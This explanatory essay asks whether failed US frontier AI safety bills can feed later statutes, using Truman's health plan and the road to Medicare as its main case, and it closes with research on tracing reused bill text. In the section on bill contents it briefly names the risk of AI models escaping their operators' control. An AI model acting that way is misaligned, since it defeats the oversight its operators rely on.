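# Failed frontier AI safety bills as sources of later law: the comparison with Truman's health plan and Medicare

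## The claim, and what can outlive a bill's defeat

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. President Lyndon B. Johnson signed it into law on 30 July 1965 at the Harry S. Truman Library in Independence, Missouri, with former President Truman beside him. Johnson chose the library to honour Truman, who had asked Congress for national health insurance in 1945 and, as Markel recounts in *How Medicare came to be, thanks to Harry S. Truman* (2014), again in 1947 and 1949. Congress ignored or blocked him each time.

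Johnson (1965), in *Remarks With President Truman at the Signing in Independence*, told the audience that Truman "planted the seeds of compassion and duty", and later that "it all started really with the man from Independence". But he also credited other people with carrying the proposal. He read out what he called an honor roll: Emanuel Celler, who had introduced a hospital insurance bill in 1952; Aime Forand, Clinton Anderson and Cecil King, who fought for the idea in the years after; and Wilbur Mills and Russell Long, who "transformed this desire into victory". He added that Congress had "originated itself" the separate plan that pays doctors' fees, which was a large part of the law.

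Others have put Truman's share higher. Markel quotes Johnson as calling him "the real daddy of Medicare", but the phrase is absent from the official text of the remarks. The Truman Library Institute, which exists to support Truman's library and is hardly neutral, writes in *Signing Medicare into Law* (2025) that Truman "created the blueprint" for the 1965 law. "Blueprint" implies that the law largely followed Truman's design, whereas "seeds" could mean almost any contribution, even just raising the subject first.

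Since 2023, legislators in Congress, California and New York have drafted many bills on the dangers of the most powerful AI systems. California and New York have each enacted a law, but Congress has not. The claim is that an AI safety bill that fails now may still contribute to a later law, as President Johnson said Truman's effort had contributed to Medicare.

### Three kinds of carry-over, and a test

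A failed bill is one that a president or governor vetoed, that legislators voted down or blocked, or that had not passed when the legislature's term ended. A successor statute is an enacted law that takes wording, provisions or purpose from such a bill. A failed bill can affect later law in three ways:

- *Reuse of text*: the later law repeats the failed bill's wording. A statute of 2028 might copy, word for word, the definition of a "safety incident" from a bill that lapsed in January 2027.
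- *Reuse of design*: the later law adopts a provision or mechanism in new wording. The failed bill required yearly outside audits of AI developers, say, and a different set of drafters writes its own audit clause.
- *Agenda effect*: the failed bill changes what legislators debate, or who has organised, without supplying the later law's content. A licensing bill loses, but the groups that campaigned for it stay together and later win a law on something milder.

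In each case the question is whether the later law would have been different, or come later, without the failed bill. A resemblance between the two is not enough to answer it. Suppose both require AI developers to publish a safety framework, a written account of how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. The statute's drafters may have taken the idea from the bill, but they may equally have taken it from the companies, several of which published such frameworks before any legislature asked them to. If the idea came from the companies, the statute would have been the same without the bill.

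Copied text is the easiest kind of carry-over to prove, because anyone can compare the two documents. But a competent drafter could often have written an equivalent clause quickly, so the copying may have changed very little. An agenda effect is harder to prove because it doesn't change the statute's wording, yet it could be the reason the statute exists. A failed bill can also delay later law, if its defeat teaches opponents how to win or convinces legislators that the subject is hopeless.

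### How American bills fail

Most bills in Congress fail without ever getting a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages. After a member introduces a bill, it usually goes to the committee responsible for its subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can examine, and its chair picks the few that will get a hearing, where witnesses speak for and against the bill, or a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to recommend it. A bill the chair doesn't pick usually goes no further.

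A bill that clears committee is placed on a calendar but may never get a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose what reaches the floor. Passing the Senate is harder because no rule there lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Senators can filibuster, delaying a vote by prolonging debate or threatening to, and it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them. The Senate can avoid the delay and the recorded votes by unanimous consent, but one objection is enough to prevent that. The two chambers must then agree on identical text, and the president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it rarely does.

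The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) shows that members introduced 5,069 bills between 3 January and 31 August 2026. Committees reported 518 measures of all kinds, and 403 measures were waiting on the Senate's calendar at the end of the period. In the same months 34 public bills became law, though some of them may have been introduced the year before. The president vetoed nothing, although the threat of a veto can stop a bill much earlier. Vetoes are probably the kind of failure that people remember best, and they have mattered more to AI legislation at state level, where California's governor vetoed the best-known AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

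A bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of the Congress in which it was introduced. Each Congress runs for two years, from 3 January of one odd-numbered year to 3 January of the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)*. Even bills that got through committee but not through both chambers "are considered dead, unless they are reintroduced", as Senator Bingaman's office explained in *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010). The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027.

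A sponsor can easily reintroduce a bill, though, by filing the same text under a new number as soon as the next Congress meets. This makes "failed" a rather loose word for federal bills, since it covers both proposals that Congress examined and rejected and proposals it never considered.

Most of the federal AI bills are of the neglected kind. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in mid-September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of measures to regulate the industry or help it grow. That same week, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on three prominent bills, which were Kennedy's, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the window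 for action before the November elections "essentially shut". The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective, listed only one enacted law as of 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent.

A bill on almost any subject would have done badly in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, so this record is not a verdict on AI bills in particular. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reports that this Congress enacted fewer laws than any other since at least the 1980s.

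### What a frontier AI safety bill contains

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. "Most capable" is too vague for a legal definition, so drafters usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The great advantage of this measure is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Legislators are more concerned with what the model will be able to do, but that is much harder to know in advance.

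Frontier AI safety bills address the risk of catastrophe from models that help someone build a weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or that escape their operators' control. Lighter bills rely mainly on disclosure, requiring developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Some also require an independent audit of whether the developer follows its framework or the law. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, told Newsweek in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that both parties seemed to support safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and reports on frameworks and incidents.

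*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stricter federal proposals under consideration in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also introduce licensing, requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model.

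How much of a bill can survive its defeat probably depends on how complex it is. A duty to report incidents takes about a page, and a later drafter can copy it into almost any technology law. A licensing system needs an agency, a budget, deadlines and an appeals process, so a later Congress could easily keep the idea and rewrite every line.

### Kingdon's streams, and why the draft must come first

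Political scientists who ask why an old proposal suddenly passes tend to start from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. Kingdon rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, commission options and then choose the best. He argued instead that three processes, which he called streams, run side by side at different speeds (Cairney and Zahariadis, *Multiple streams analysis*, 2016).

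The problem stream consists of the issues that policymakers are paying attention to. They can seriously attend to only a few at a time, often after an accident or a crisis, and then they move on to others. In the policy stream, congressional staff, academics and analysts at interest groups work on proposals, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the problem the proposal eventually addresses. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in the public mood and pressure from organised interests, which alter what politicians are willing to do. Major change requires the three streams to meet, and Kingdon calls the short period in which they can a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

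Work in the policy stream is slow. Kingdon called it "softening up", and the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* includes his description of the process: "ideas are floated, bills introduced, speeches made", then people react, and the drafters amend their proposals and try again. On this view, introducing a bill is a way to try out an idea, as giving a speech is, so a sponsor whose bill fails has not necessarily wasted the effort. Kingdon also wrote that a proposal has to be workable, fit the values of specialists, have a tolerable cost, and stand some chance with the public and elected officials, and many proposals are scaled back along the way.

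In Kingdon's account, attention to a problem comes and goes quickly, while a workable proposal for a major change can take years or decades to mature. Anyone who begins drafting when the attention arrives will finish after it has gone. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon as saying that when the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Kingdon also thought that politicians may keep their attention on a problem only if they know that somebody has a solution. The advocates who succeed, his "policy entrepreneurs", keep a proposal ready until they can attach it to a problem or to another bill that is already moving.

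If Kingdon is right, wholesale copying should be fairly rare. Years of amending a bill, trimming it and combining it with other proposals should change its wording but leave its design recognisable.

Cairney admires Kingdon's theory but complains that most scholars apply it superficially. One review he cites counted 311 applications between 2000 and 2014. After any law passes, it is easy to say that a window had opened. Researchers have also found exceptions. Peter Hall's work on Britain suggests that in a deep enough crisis, slowly getting people used to a new idea stops mattering, because policymakers discard the old ideas along with the people who held them.

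*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé 2026) reviews several other revisions that bear directly on failed bills. Nicole Herweg and colleagues divide the policy window into an agenda window, which yields a proposal, and a decision window, in which the proposal has to survive vetoes and win enough votes among the parties. Øvald, revising their model, argues that the agenda window yields only a commitment to act, and that politicians bargain over the content afterwards. That would leave more room for new drafting and make an old draft less valuable than Kingdon supposed. Thomas Birkland found that whether a disaster opens a window depends largely on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. This supports the agenda effect, since a failed bill can leave such groups behind.

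Kingdon's argument also doesn't fully support the claim about AI bills. He gives a reason to have a proposal ready, but it need not be a bill that failed in the same legislature. Cairney points out that policymakers often import proposals that another government has already tested and argued over. A Congress in a hurry could borrow from a state law, the European Union or a think tank's report. An introduced bill can have advantages over a report. Its sponsor has usually worked with the chamber's lawyers to turn the policy into statutory language, and may have recruited co-sponsors. If there was a hearing, agencies and companies have put their objections on the record, and the next drafter can answer them. A bill that never gets a hearing leaves that drafter only its wording and perhaps a list of co-sponsors.

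## From Truman's 1945 plan to Medicare: what was kept and what was dropped

Truman's health insurance plan seems to have contributed to Medicare mainly by failing, which led officials to look for something smaller. Senators held 35 days of hearings on his bill in 1946 alone, and the country argued about it for five years, but most of the content of the law Johnson signed in 1965 came from other bills, the oldest of which dates from 1952.

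### What Truman asked for

Truman sent his message to Congress on 19 November 1945. In the text, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *A National Health Program* (1945), he began with the military draft: examiners had found about 30 percent of the men they saw unfit for service. He then asked for five things:

- federal money to help build hospitals and health centres
- larger grants to the states for public health and for the care of mothers and children
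- support for medical schools and medical research
- compulsory health insurance
- cash payments to replace wages lost through sickness or disability

People fought mostly over the insurance. Truman called it "the heart" of his programme in his *Special Message to the Congress on Health and Disability Insurance* of May 1947. He wanted to build it on Social Security, the federal old-age scheme created in 1935. Social Security is social insurance, in which people earn a right to benefits by paying contributions, usually from their wages.

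Truman's 1945 plan would insure everyone who worked for a living, including farmers, domestic workers and the self-employed, along with their dependents. Public agencies would pay the premiums of the needy. The insurance would cover medical, hospital, nursing and laboratory services, and as much dental care as the supply of dentists and money allowed. Truman put the cost at about 4 percent of earnings, on perhaps the first $3,600 a year, and left Congress to decide how much should come from premiums and how much from general taxes. Patients would choose their doctors, and doctors could join the scheme, stay out, or treat patients both inside and outside it. Truman told Congress twice that this was not socialized medicine, which he defined as a system in which doctors work as government employees.

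Truman told Congress that "none of this is really new", and both his health message and the bill that went with it were revisions. *The Evolution of Medicare*, a history the Social Security Administration commissioned in the 1960s, reports that officials had drafted the original message for Franklin Roosevelt, who died before he could send it. Senators Robert Wagner and James Murray and Representative John Dingell had introduced the first Wagner-Murray-Dingell bill in June 1943, without Roosevelt's public support, and it died in committee.

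The American Historical Association's *Is Your Health the Nation's Business?* (1946), a pamphlet for soldiers, sets out the terms of that first bill. Employers and employees would each pay 1.5 percent of the first $3,000 of wages into a fund that would cover unlimited doctors' care and up to 30 days in hospital. The doctors in each area would vote on whether to be paid by fee, by salary, or by a fixed sum for each patient. The November 1945 version no longer bound outvoted doctors to the result.

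The November version, which got the long hearings, also differed in not saying who would pay. An earlier revision, introduced in May 1945, contained taxes, so it had gone to the two committees that handle tax bills, and neither was friendly. According to *National Health Act*, a page by the national health insurance campaign group Healthcare-NOW, the sponsors then took out the financing, which let them send the Senate bill, S. 1606, to a committee that Murray chaired. The bill would have covered anyone who had earned wages in six of the previous twelve quarters, their dependents, and people old enough to be eligible for Social Security benefits. That last group is close to the population Medicare eventually served. The Surgeon General would have run the scheme, and a separate programme would have given the states grants for the needy.

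### The part that passed at once

In 1946 Congress did enact the first item on Truman's list, hospital construction. The Hill-Burton Act gave the states federal grants to survey their hospitals and build new ones. It looks like an unusually quick case of a failed bill providing the text for a later law. According to a footnote in the Social Security Administration's history, Congress lifted the Act "almost intact" from the original Wagner-Murray-Dingell bill.

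The American Historical Association's 1946 pamphlet contradicts this. It describes Hill-Burton as a separate bill, introduced in the spring of 1945, months before Truman's message. It also reports that the 1943 bill had no provision for building hospitals, which was one of the complaints against it, and that the November 1945 version had no money for them either. Perhaps the footnote refers to the revision of May 1945. But the pamphlet was written while both bills were pending and goes through their provisions one by one, so it is probably the better guide. By its account, the American Medical Association (AMA), the main organisation of American doctors, supported Hill-Burton, as did the hospitals, the unions and the farm groups. With that support, the bill would very likely have passed without Truman.

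Part of the fifth item also became law in 1956, when Congress added cash benefits to Social Security for people aged 50 and over who were totally and permanently disabled. In April 1949 Truman had told Congress that there was no longer "any substantial difference of opinion" on most of his recommendations (Truman Library, 1949), but the insurance was still disputed.

### Two defeats, 1946 and 1949–50

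Murray's committee heard witnesses on S. 1606 from April to July 1946. The Republicans, led by Senator Robert Taft, walked out after Murray asked participants not to call the bill socialist or communist. The bill had no chance in the House, where the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, refused to hold a hearing on it. Murray shelved it. *Social Security Act Amendments of 1946* (Angela Murray, 1946) describes what Congress passed that summer instead. The Ways and Means chairman said there was no time for "basic changes", and the law mainly adjusted welfare grants, froze a tax rate and protected the families of veterans.

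Taft's own bill would have given the states about $200 million in grants to subsidise private insurance for people who could not afford medical care. The administration rejected it, partly because it feared the bill would delay universal insurance. Republicans revived Taft's idea in 1949 and 1960, and the AMA took it up in 1965, but Congress never passed it.

Truman won the 1948 election, and the Democrats regained Congress. According to Healthcare-NOW's *Index of Information on the National Health Insurance and Public Health Act*, a subcommittee chaired by Murray held 15 days of hearings in May and June 1949 on a new version of the insurance bill and three other health bills. The insurance bill again did not get out of committee. The AMA was by then running a national campaign against it, and several of the bill's supporters lost their seats in 1950. Truman left the proposal out of his State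 of the Union message in 1952, seven years after he first made it, and neither chamber had voted on it in that time.

### The retreat of 1951–52

After the 1950 election, Oscar Ewing, who headed the federal agency in charge of Social Security, wanted an alternative to Truman's bill, which clearly had no chance of passing. Officials under him had been working on one, and they proposed health insurance only for people already drawing Social Security benefits, most of whom were old.

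The Social Security Administration's *The Fourth Round*, a later chapter of the same history, gives their reasons. The smaller plan would cost far less, establish the principle of government health insurance, and give officials some practice in running it. It was also hard to argue against helping Americans over 65, since two-thirds of them had incomes below $1,000 a year and only one in eight had health insurance.

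Thomas Parran of the Public Health Service had already suggested the idea in 1937, and a Social Security official suggested it again in a March 1944 memorandum. Nobody followed up either suggestion. The officials of 1950 seem not to have used them, since the history describes their plan as developed "de novo".

Ewing announced the idea to the press in the summer of 1951. Truman would not commit himself to it, because he had appointed a commission on health needs and did not want to pre-empt its findings or bind the next Democratic candidate. On 10 April 1952 Murray and Hubert Humphrey in the Senate, and Dingell and Emanuel Celler in the House, introduced identical bills without his backing. *The New York Times* called the prospects for action that session "remote", and Congress did not act on the bills before it ended.

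These bills kept the central device of the 1945 plan, a right to care that people earn by contributing from their wages, but dropped coverage of the working population. *Social Security Amendments of 1965* (Cohen and Ball, 1965) is an official summary of the new law, published two months after Johnson signed it. Wilbur Cohen had been the administration's chief strategist on Medicare, and Robert Ball ran Social Security. Their legislative history starts the line of hospital insurance bills in 1952 rather than with Truman's message.

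### Forand, Kerr-Mills and King-Anderson

President Eisenhower opposed health insurance under Social Security, and the idea made no progress for five years. In 1957 Representative Aime Forand introduced a new version, H.R. 9467, which would have paid for up to 60 days in hospital, along with surgery and nursing-home care, for everyone drawing Social Security benefits. A task force from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had reworked the earlier bill with help from Social Security staff, and then persuaded Forand to introduce it because he sat on Ways and Means. History News Network credits Forand with coming up with this smaller plan as a first step towards national insurance, but he only sponsored it.

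The committee held hearings in 1958 and 1959. It rejected the Forand bill by 17 votes to 8 in March 1960, and again by the same margin a few months later. It also rejected a version that covered only hospital costs, by 16 votes to 9.

Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman, then wrote a compromise with the AMA's cooperation. Since 1950 the federal government had helped the states pay doctors and hospitals directly for treating people on welfare. Mills extended these payments to old people who were not on welfare but could not afford their medical bills. The House passed his bill 381–23, and the Senate passed an amended version 91–2. It became the Kerr-Mills Act, named after Mills and Senator Robert Kerr. Before the Senate's final vote, on 23 August 1960, Senators Clinton Anderson and John F. Kennedy tried to add hospital insurance under Social Security to the bill. They lost 51–44 in the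 Senate's first floor vote on government health insurance.

Opponents of social insurance hoped that Kerr-Mills would make it unnecessary, but the states were slow to use the law. After more than three years, only 32 states had a programme running, and five states were receiving 83 percent of the federal money. When the Ways and Means Committee recommended Medicare in 1965, it gave the failure of some states to carry out Kerr-Mills as a reason in its report.

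After Kennedy became president, Anderson and Representative Cecil King introduced the administration's bill in 1961. A task force under Cohen had advised Kennedy to limit it to the elderly and leave out doctors' fees, hoping that doctors would object less, but they objected just as much. The bill stalled in Ways and Means, where supporters counted ten votes in favour and fifteen against.

In 1962 Anderson therefore tried the Senate again. He negotiated a compromise with Senator Jacob Javits to win over some Republicans. It used general taxes to cover old people who had no Social Security entitlement, let private organisations such as Blue Cross handle payments to hospitals, and gave people the option of private insurance. On 17 July the Senate voted 52–48 to set the amendment aside. The sponsors had hoped for the support of ten Republicans but got only five. The next King-Anderson bill dropped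 the private insurance option as technically doubtful, but the other two concessions are in the 1965 law.

The Senate finally approved hospital insurance on 2 September 1964, by 49 votes to 44, as an amendment to a House bill that raised Social Security pensions. The two chambers appointed a committee to reconcile their versions, but Mills and the other House members on it refused any health insurance under Social Security, and the senators refused a bill without it. The whole bill, including the pension increase, died in early October.

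### The combination of 1965

The election of November 1964 gave the Democrats their largest majorities since the 1930s, and Mills indicated that he could now support a wage tax for health insurance. King introduced the administration's bill on 4 January 1965 as H.R. 1. Its table of contents, in the U.S. Congress' *HR 1* (1965), lists a federal hospital insurance trust fund, a transitional rule for old people without Social Security entitlement, a section on aliens, another on people convicted of subversive activities, and parallel arrangements for railway workers. Cohen and Ball's description of the law that passed includes a counterpart to each of these. They call the hospital plan in Mills's bill "similar to the program proposed by the King-Anderson bill". The main difference they mention is that Mills wanted the hospital tax kept separate from existing Social Security taxes.

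The insurance for doctors' fees came from John Byrnes, the senior Republican on Ways and Means, who had proposed a voluntary federal scheme for the elderly, paid for partly by premiums and partly from general taxes. Mills used this arrangement to cover doctors, whom King-Anderson had left out. Byrnes would have scaled the premium to each person's pension, but the law set a flat $3 a month, matched by $3 from the government. The AMA was advertising its own alternative, Eldercare, as more comprehensive than Medicare, and according to the Social Security Administration's history, the advertisements also provoked the committee into widening the bill.

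Mills enlarged Kerr-Mills into Medicaid, which gave the states grants to pay for the medical care of needy people who were old, blind or disabled, and of families with dependent children. Truman's bill had also included grants to the states for the needy, which Healthcare-NOW calls a precursor of Medicaid. But the payments that grew into Medicaid can be traced through laws enacted in 1950, 1960 and 1965, and they were in place before Truman's bill had any successor.

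Ways and Means approved the new bill, H.R. 6675, on 23 March by 17 votes to 8, the same margin by which it had rejected Forand's. The House passed it 313–115 on 8 April, after more narrowly rejecting a motion to send it back to committee, 191–236. The Senate passed its version 68–21 on 9 July. The House approved the final text 307–116 on 27 July, with Republicans split 70 for and 68 against. The Senate approved it 70–24 on 28 July, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 89th Congress > Senate > Vote 174* and the Social Security Administration's *Vote Tallies for Passage of Medicare in 1965*, though Cohen and Ball date the vote to 29 July.

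The table compares Truman's plan, including the bill that carried it, with the law of 1965.

| | Plan of 1945 | Law of 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | All workers and their dependents; public agencies pay for the needy | Nearly everyone aged 65 and over | Narrowed |
| Hospital care | Included | Up to 90 days per illness, with charges to the patient; some nursing-home and home care afterwards | Reused, by way of the bills of 1952–64 |
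| Doctors' care | Included | Optional insurance, paying 80 percent of the bill above $50 a year | Dropped in 1961; restored from a Republican bill |
| Dental care | As far as resources allowed | None of the ordinary kind | Dropped |
| Financing | About 4 percent of earnings, from premiums and general taxes in a ratio left to Congress | For hospitals, a wage tax of 0.35 percent each on employer and employee in 1966, rising to 0.8 percent by 1987; for doctors, premiums matched from general taxes | Wage contributions reused at a much lower rate; matched premiums adapted from the Republican bill |
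| Administration | A national fund with local administration; the Surgeon General in charge | The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare in charge; state agencies and private insurers do much of the work | Federal control reused; role for private organisations added in the 1962 compromise |
| Doctors' pay | Rates adjusted locally; fees, salaries or fixed sums per patient | "Reasonable" charges, judged by the doctor's usual fees and local rates | Replaced with terms closer to existing practice |
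| Care of the poor | Premiums paid by public agencies; grants to the states | Grants to the states (Medicaid) | Taken from Kerr-Mills |
| Lost wages | Cash benefits in sickness and disability | Outside Medicare | Partly enacted in 1956 |

The difference in scale is clearest in the funding per worker. For a worker earning at the wage ceiling, Truman's 4 percent would have come to $144 a year. The 1966 hospital tax came to about $46, including the employer's share, even though its wage ceiling was nearly twice as high.

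### Would the law have been different without Truman's plan?

The bills of 1952 to 1964 were fairly clearly a source for Medicare. Mills could produce a 296-page bill in under three months because most of its parts already existed. The hospital plan had been through four Congresses of hearings, votes and redrafting. Without those failed bills, Congress might still have passed something for the elderly in 1965, but it would probably have looked more like Kerr-Mills, or it would have taken longer. The reuse of design is well documented, and H.R. 1 suggests that a good deal of the text was reused as well.

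Truman's own plan does much worse on the test. Truman did not originate the feature it most obviously shares with Medicare, insurance paid for through Social Security contributions. The 1943 bill already included it, and the contributions date from the Social Security Act of 1935. An official in 1950 who wanted to insure old people would have thought of Social Security even without Truman's message, as Parran had in 1937.

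The case for an agenda effect is better. The idea for the small plan came up inside the government three times. Officials shelved it in 1937 and 1944, but in 1950, just after the large plan had failed, the head of the agency asked for a memorandum on it and took the memorandum to the White House. This is decent evidence that the large plan's defeat made officials interested in the small one. Murray and Dingell, who had sponsored the large plan, then sponsored the small one too. Truman was also the first president to put a general health insurance proposal before Congress as his administration's own, which gave the Democrats a position to return to.

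But old people's medical bills would have become a political problem even without Truman's plan. The number of old people grew from about 12 million in 1950 to 17.5 million in 1963, hospital costs were rising by nearly 7 percent a year, and insurers regarded the old as bad risks. Truman's fight may even have delayed Medicare. By the autumn of 1950 many candidates were avoiding the subject of health insurance, and no committee held a hearing on the narrower plan until 1958. After the 1960 election, the AMA's chief strategist urged doctors to refuse all compromise and reminded them, "that's the way we won last time". If somebody had taken up the 1944 memorandum, Congress might have had a modest bill for the elderly in front of it in 1945, before the AMA had built a campaign, though nobody can know whether it would have passed.

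Historians disagree about how far Medicare descended from Truman's plan. The foreword to Peter Corning's *The Evolution of Medicare* presents Medicare as the result of a "gradual evolution" of one idea over three decades, and a PBS column on the anniversary of Truman's message says the 1945 plan was the reason for Johnson's tribute. Monte Poen subtitled his book on Truman and the medical lobby *The Genesis of Medicare*. Other scholars emphasise the break between the two plans. Paul Starr called his 1982 article on the subject "Transformation of defeat", and Theodore Marmor and Jonathan Oberlander, who both wrote political histories of Medicare, treat the plan for the elderly as a new, incremental strategy that reformers adopted because Truman had lost. Rosenblatt, in a retrospective written as a news report from the day of the signing, says more bluntly that Johnson succeeded by cutting the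 programme down from all Americans to the old. David Blumenthal and James Morone have used Johnson's recorded telephone calls to argue that he did more behind the scenes to enlarge the 1965 bill than earlier accounts allowed, which shifts some of the credit from earlier reformers to him.

The two camps agree on most of the events but differ on whether the 1951 plan was the first part of Truman's programme or a replacement for it. Its designers' reasons fit either reading, because they wanted both to establish the principle of government health insurance and to propose something cheaper that Congress might pass. Either way, Congress did not enact universal insurance in 1965 and has not done so since, so by the standard Truman used in 1947, the central part of his programme has still not become law.

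Johnson's tribute carries some weight as evidence because he knew the history at first hand. As majority leader in 1960 he had gathered votes for the Anderson-Kennedy amendment, and in 1964 he had pressed the Senate to hold out for Medicare. But he also had a reason to be generous, since the ceremony was arranged to honour Truman. Some of his aides had worried that it would recall Truman's plan, and with it the charge of socialized medicine, when the government needed doctors to cooperate with the new programme. Johnson went despite some political risk, which suggests that he meant what he said. The aides' worry also shows that people close to the law preferred to keep it apart from the 1945 plan. Cohen and Ball may have started their account in 1952 for the same reason, although Johnson's honor roll also began that year, with Celler.

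## How often the content of failed bills reaches the statute book

Congress enacted Medicare's hospital plan after thirteen years of failed bills, but one case isn't enough to tell whether that is common. Most researchers have traced laws back to their sources rather than following failed bills forward, which makes failed bills seem to lead to laws more often than they do.

### Incubation

The political scientist Nelson Polsby examined the origins of eight government initiatives, including Medicare, the Peace Corps and the Truman Doctrine, in *Political Innovation in America* (1985), and distinguished two types. In the acute type, a problem appears, officials improvise an answer, and Congress adopts it within months. The Truman Doctrine fits that description. Britain told Washington in February 1947 that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey, and by May Congress had voted to send them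 aid. In the incubated type, which includes Medicare, somebody proposes the policy years before it can pass, and senators, specialists and interest groups keep it alive while support grows or the problem gets worse.

Kingdon's streams model explains why a ready proposal has an advantage when a policy window opens. Polsby's concept of incubation adds that particular people have to keep the proposal alive until then. Congress suits this work because members can reintroduce a bill with little effort. Polsby's acute cases, in which the government acted quickly, count against Kingdon because they suggest that a major policy can sometimes be written from scratch. If the next big AI law is acute in this sense, drafts from 2024 or 2026 may matter very little.

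The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews was unimpressed by Polsby's search for origins. The reviewer argued that once Kennedy had suggested the Peace Corps at the University of Michigan, the idea gained its own momentum and its earlier history seemed irrelevant. The same doubt applies to Truman's plan as a source of Medicare. Polsby's cases also can't show how many proposals people developed for years without getting them adopted, because the government adopted all eight initiatives he studied.

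### Matching the text of bills

About 300 of the 10,000 bills in a typical Congress become law, or 3 percent, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. This rate counts a bill as a failure even if its contents pass in another bill. Senator Abraham Ribicoff's car safety bill, for example, stalled in committee in 1965 despite twelve co-sponsors. Early the next year the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, introduced a bill that used much of Ribicoff's language, and it became the main federal law on vehicle safety.

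In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) developed a computer method for finding such borrowing and tried it on the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010. The bill's official history is almost useless for this purpose because, as they point out in *Cracking the black box of lawmaking* (2015), it started as seven pages on mortgage subsidies for service members and ended as more than 900 pages on health care.

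The researchers first divided every version of every bill from the Congress of 2009–10 into sections. Under drafting rules, a section should contain a single proposition as far as possible, so it is a reasonable stand-in for one policy idea. They define a policy idea narrowly, as a grant of legal authority, meaning a rule about what governments, companies or people can or cannot do. The 11,081 bills yielded 119,704 distinct sections, or about 7.2 billion pairs to compare. To make this manageable, they discarded very common ten-word sequences and kept only the pairs that shared at least five of the rest, which left about 1.6 million pairs.

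They then scored each pair with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which geneticists developed for comparing DNA sequences. It looks for the stretch of text where two sections match best:

- each matching character adds 2 points
- each mismatched character subtracts 1 point
- a gap, where one section has *k* extra characters that the other lacks, subtracts 5 + 0.5*k* points

Let H(i, j) be the best score for a stretch that ends at character i of one section and character j of the other. Then

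H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + w, E(i, j), F(i, j) }

where w is 2 if the two characters match and −1 if they don't, and E and F are the best scores for stretches that end in a gap in one section or the other. The highest value of H is the score for the pair. Because H can't fall below zero, unrelated text before or after the matching stretch costs nothing. Small edits don't cost much either. If a later drafter inserts a 20-character phrase into a copied clause, the score falls by 15 points, which is what seven or eight matching characters add.

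In June 2009 Senator Jeff Merkley introduced a bill to make employers give nursing mothers break time and a private place, other than a bathroom, to express milk. His bill never got out of committee, but the Affordable Care Act contains a lightly edited version of the clause. The matching text covers only 59 percent of Merkley's section and 55 percent of the Act's, so a program that compared whole sections might have missed it. Evidence outside the text also links the bill to the Act. Representative Carolyn Maloney, who sponsored the same bill in the House and had worked on the idea for several Congresses, announced on her website that its provision had passed as part of the reform.

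The harder problem was boilerplate, the standard clauses that authorise spending, set up a commission or require a report. Bills with different policies can have a page of it in common. Wilkerson and his co-authors had three people read a sample of 3,400 matches involving the Act. Only about 16 percent contained a shared policy idea, and boilerplate was the largest category. The team used these judgments to train a program to recognise boilerplate, and then to find the score that best separated real matches from the rest. The cutoff was 1,046 points, roughly the score for an exact copy of ninety words.

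In tests, this procedure found 97 percent of the shared ideas the readers had identified, but only 65 percent of the matches it flagged were real. Most of the false matches were boilerplate the program had failed to recognise. The team then labelled about 2,000 more matches to improve the filter, and dropped any match that didn't contain "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended". The 65 percent figure predates these changes, so the final results should be more accurate, though it is unclear by how much.

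Of the Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 (72 percent) matched sections of earlier bills. The matches came from 204 bills, only four of which became law. But 72 percent overstates the share that came from failed bills, because the 204 include four large bills that congressional committees had written as drafts of the same reform. Party leaders moved the contents of those drafts to another bill, so the drafts themselves did not become law. A better figure is the 124 sections, or 29 percent, that matched bills published before 17 September 2009, the date Wilkerson and colleagues give for the first committee draft. Even this may be somewhat high, because their timeline puts the House draft in July.

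About a quarter of the matching bills had Republican sponsors, although no Republican voted for the Act. Senator Charles Grassley, for example, had worked for years on a bill about nursing home transparency, and the Democrats kept his language in the reform even after he announced that he would oppose it. A useful provision can apparently be enacted even when its own bill has failed and its sponsor opposes the law that includes it.

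### Bills that pass inside other bills

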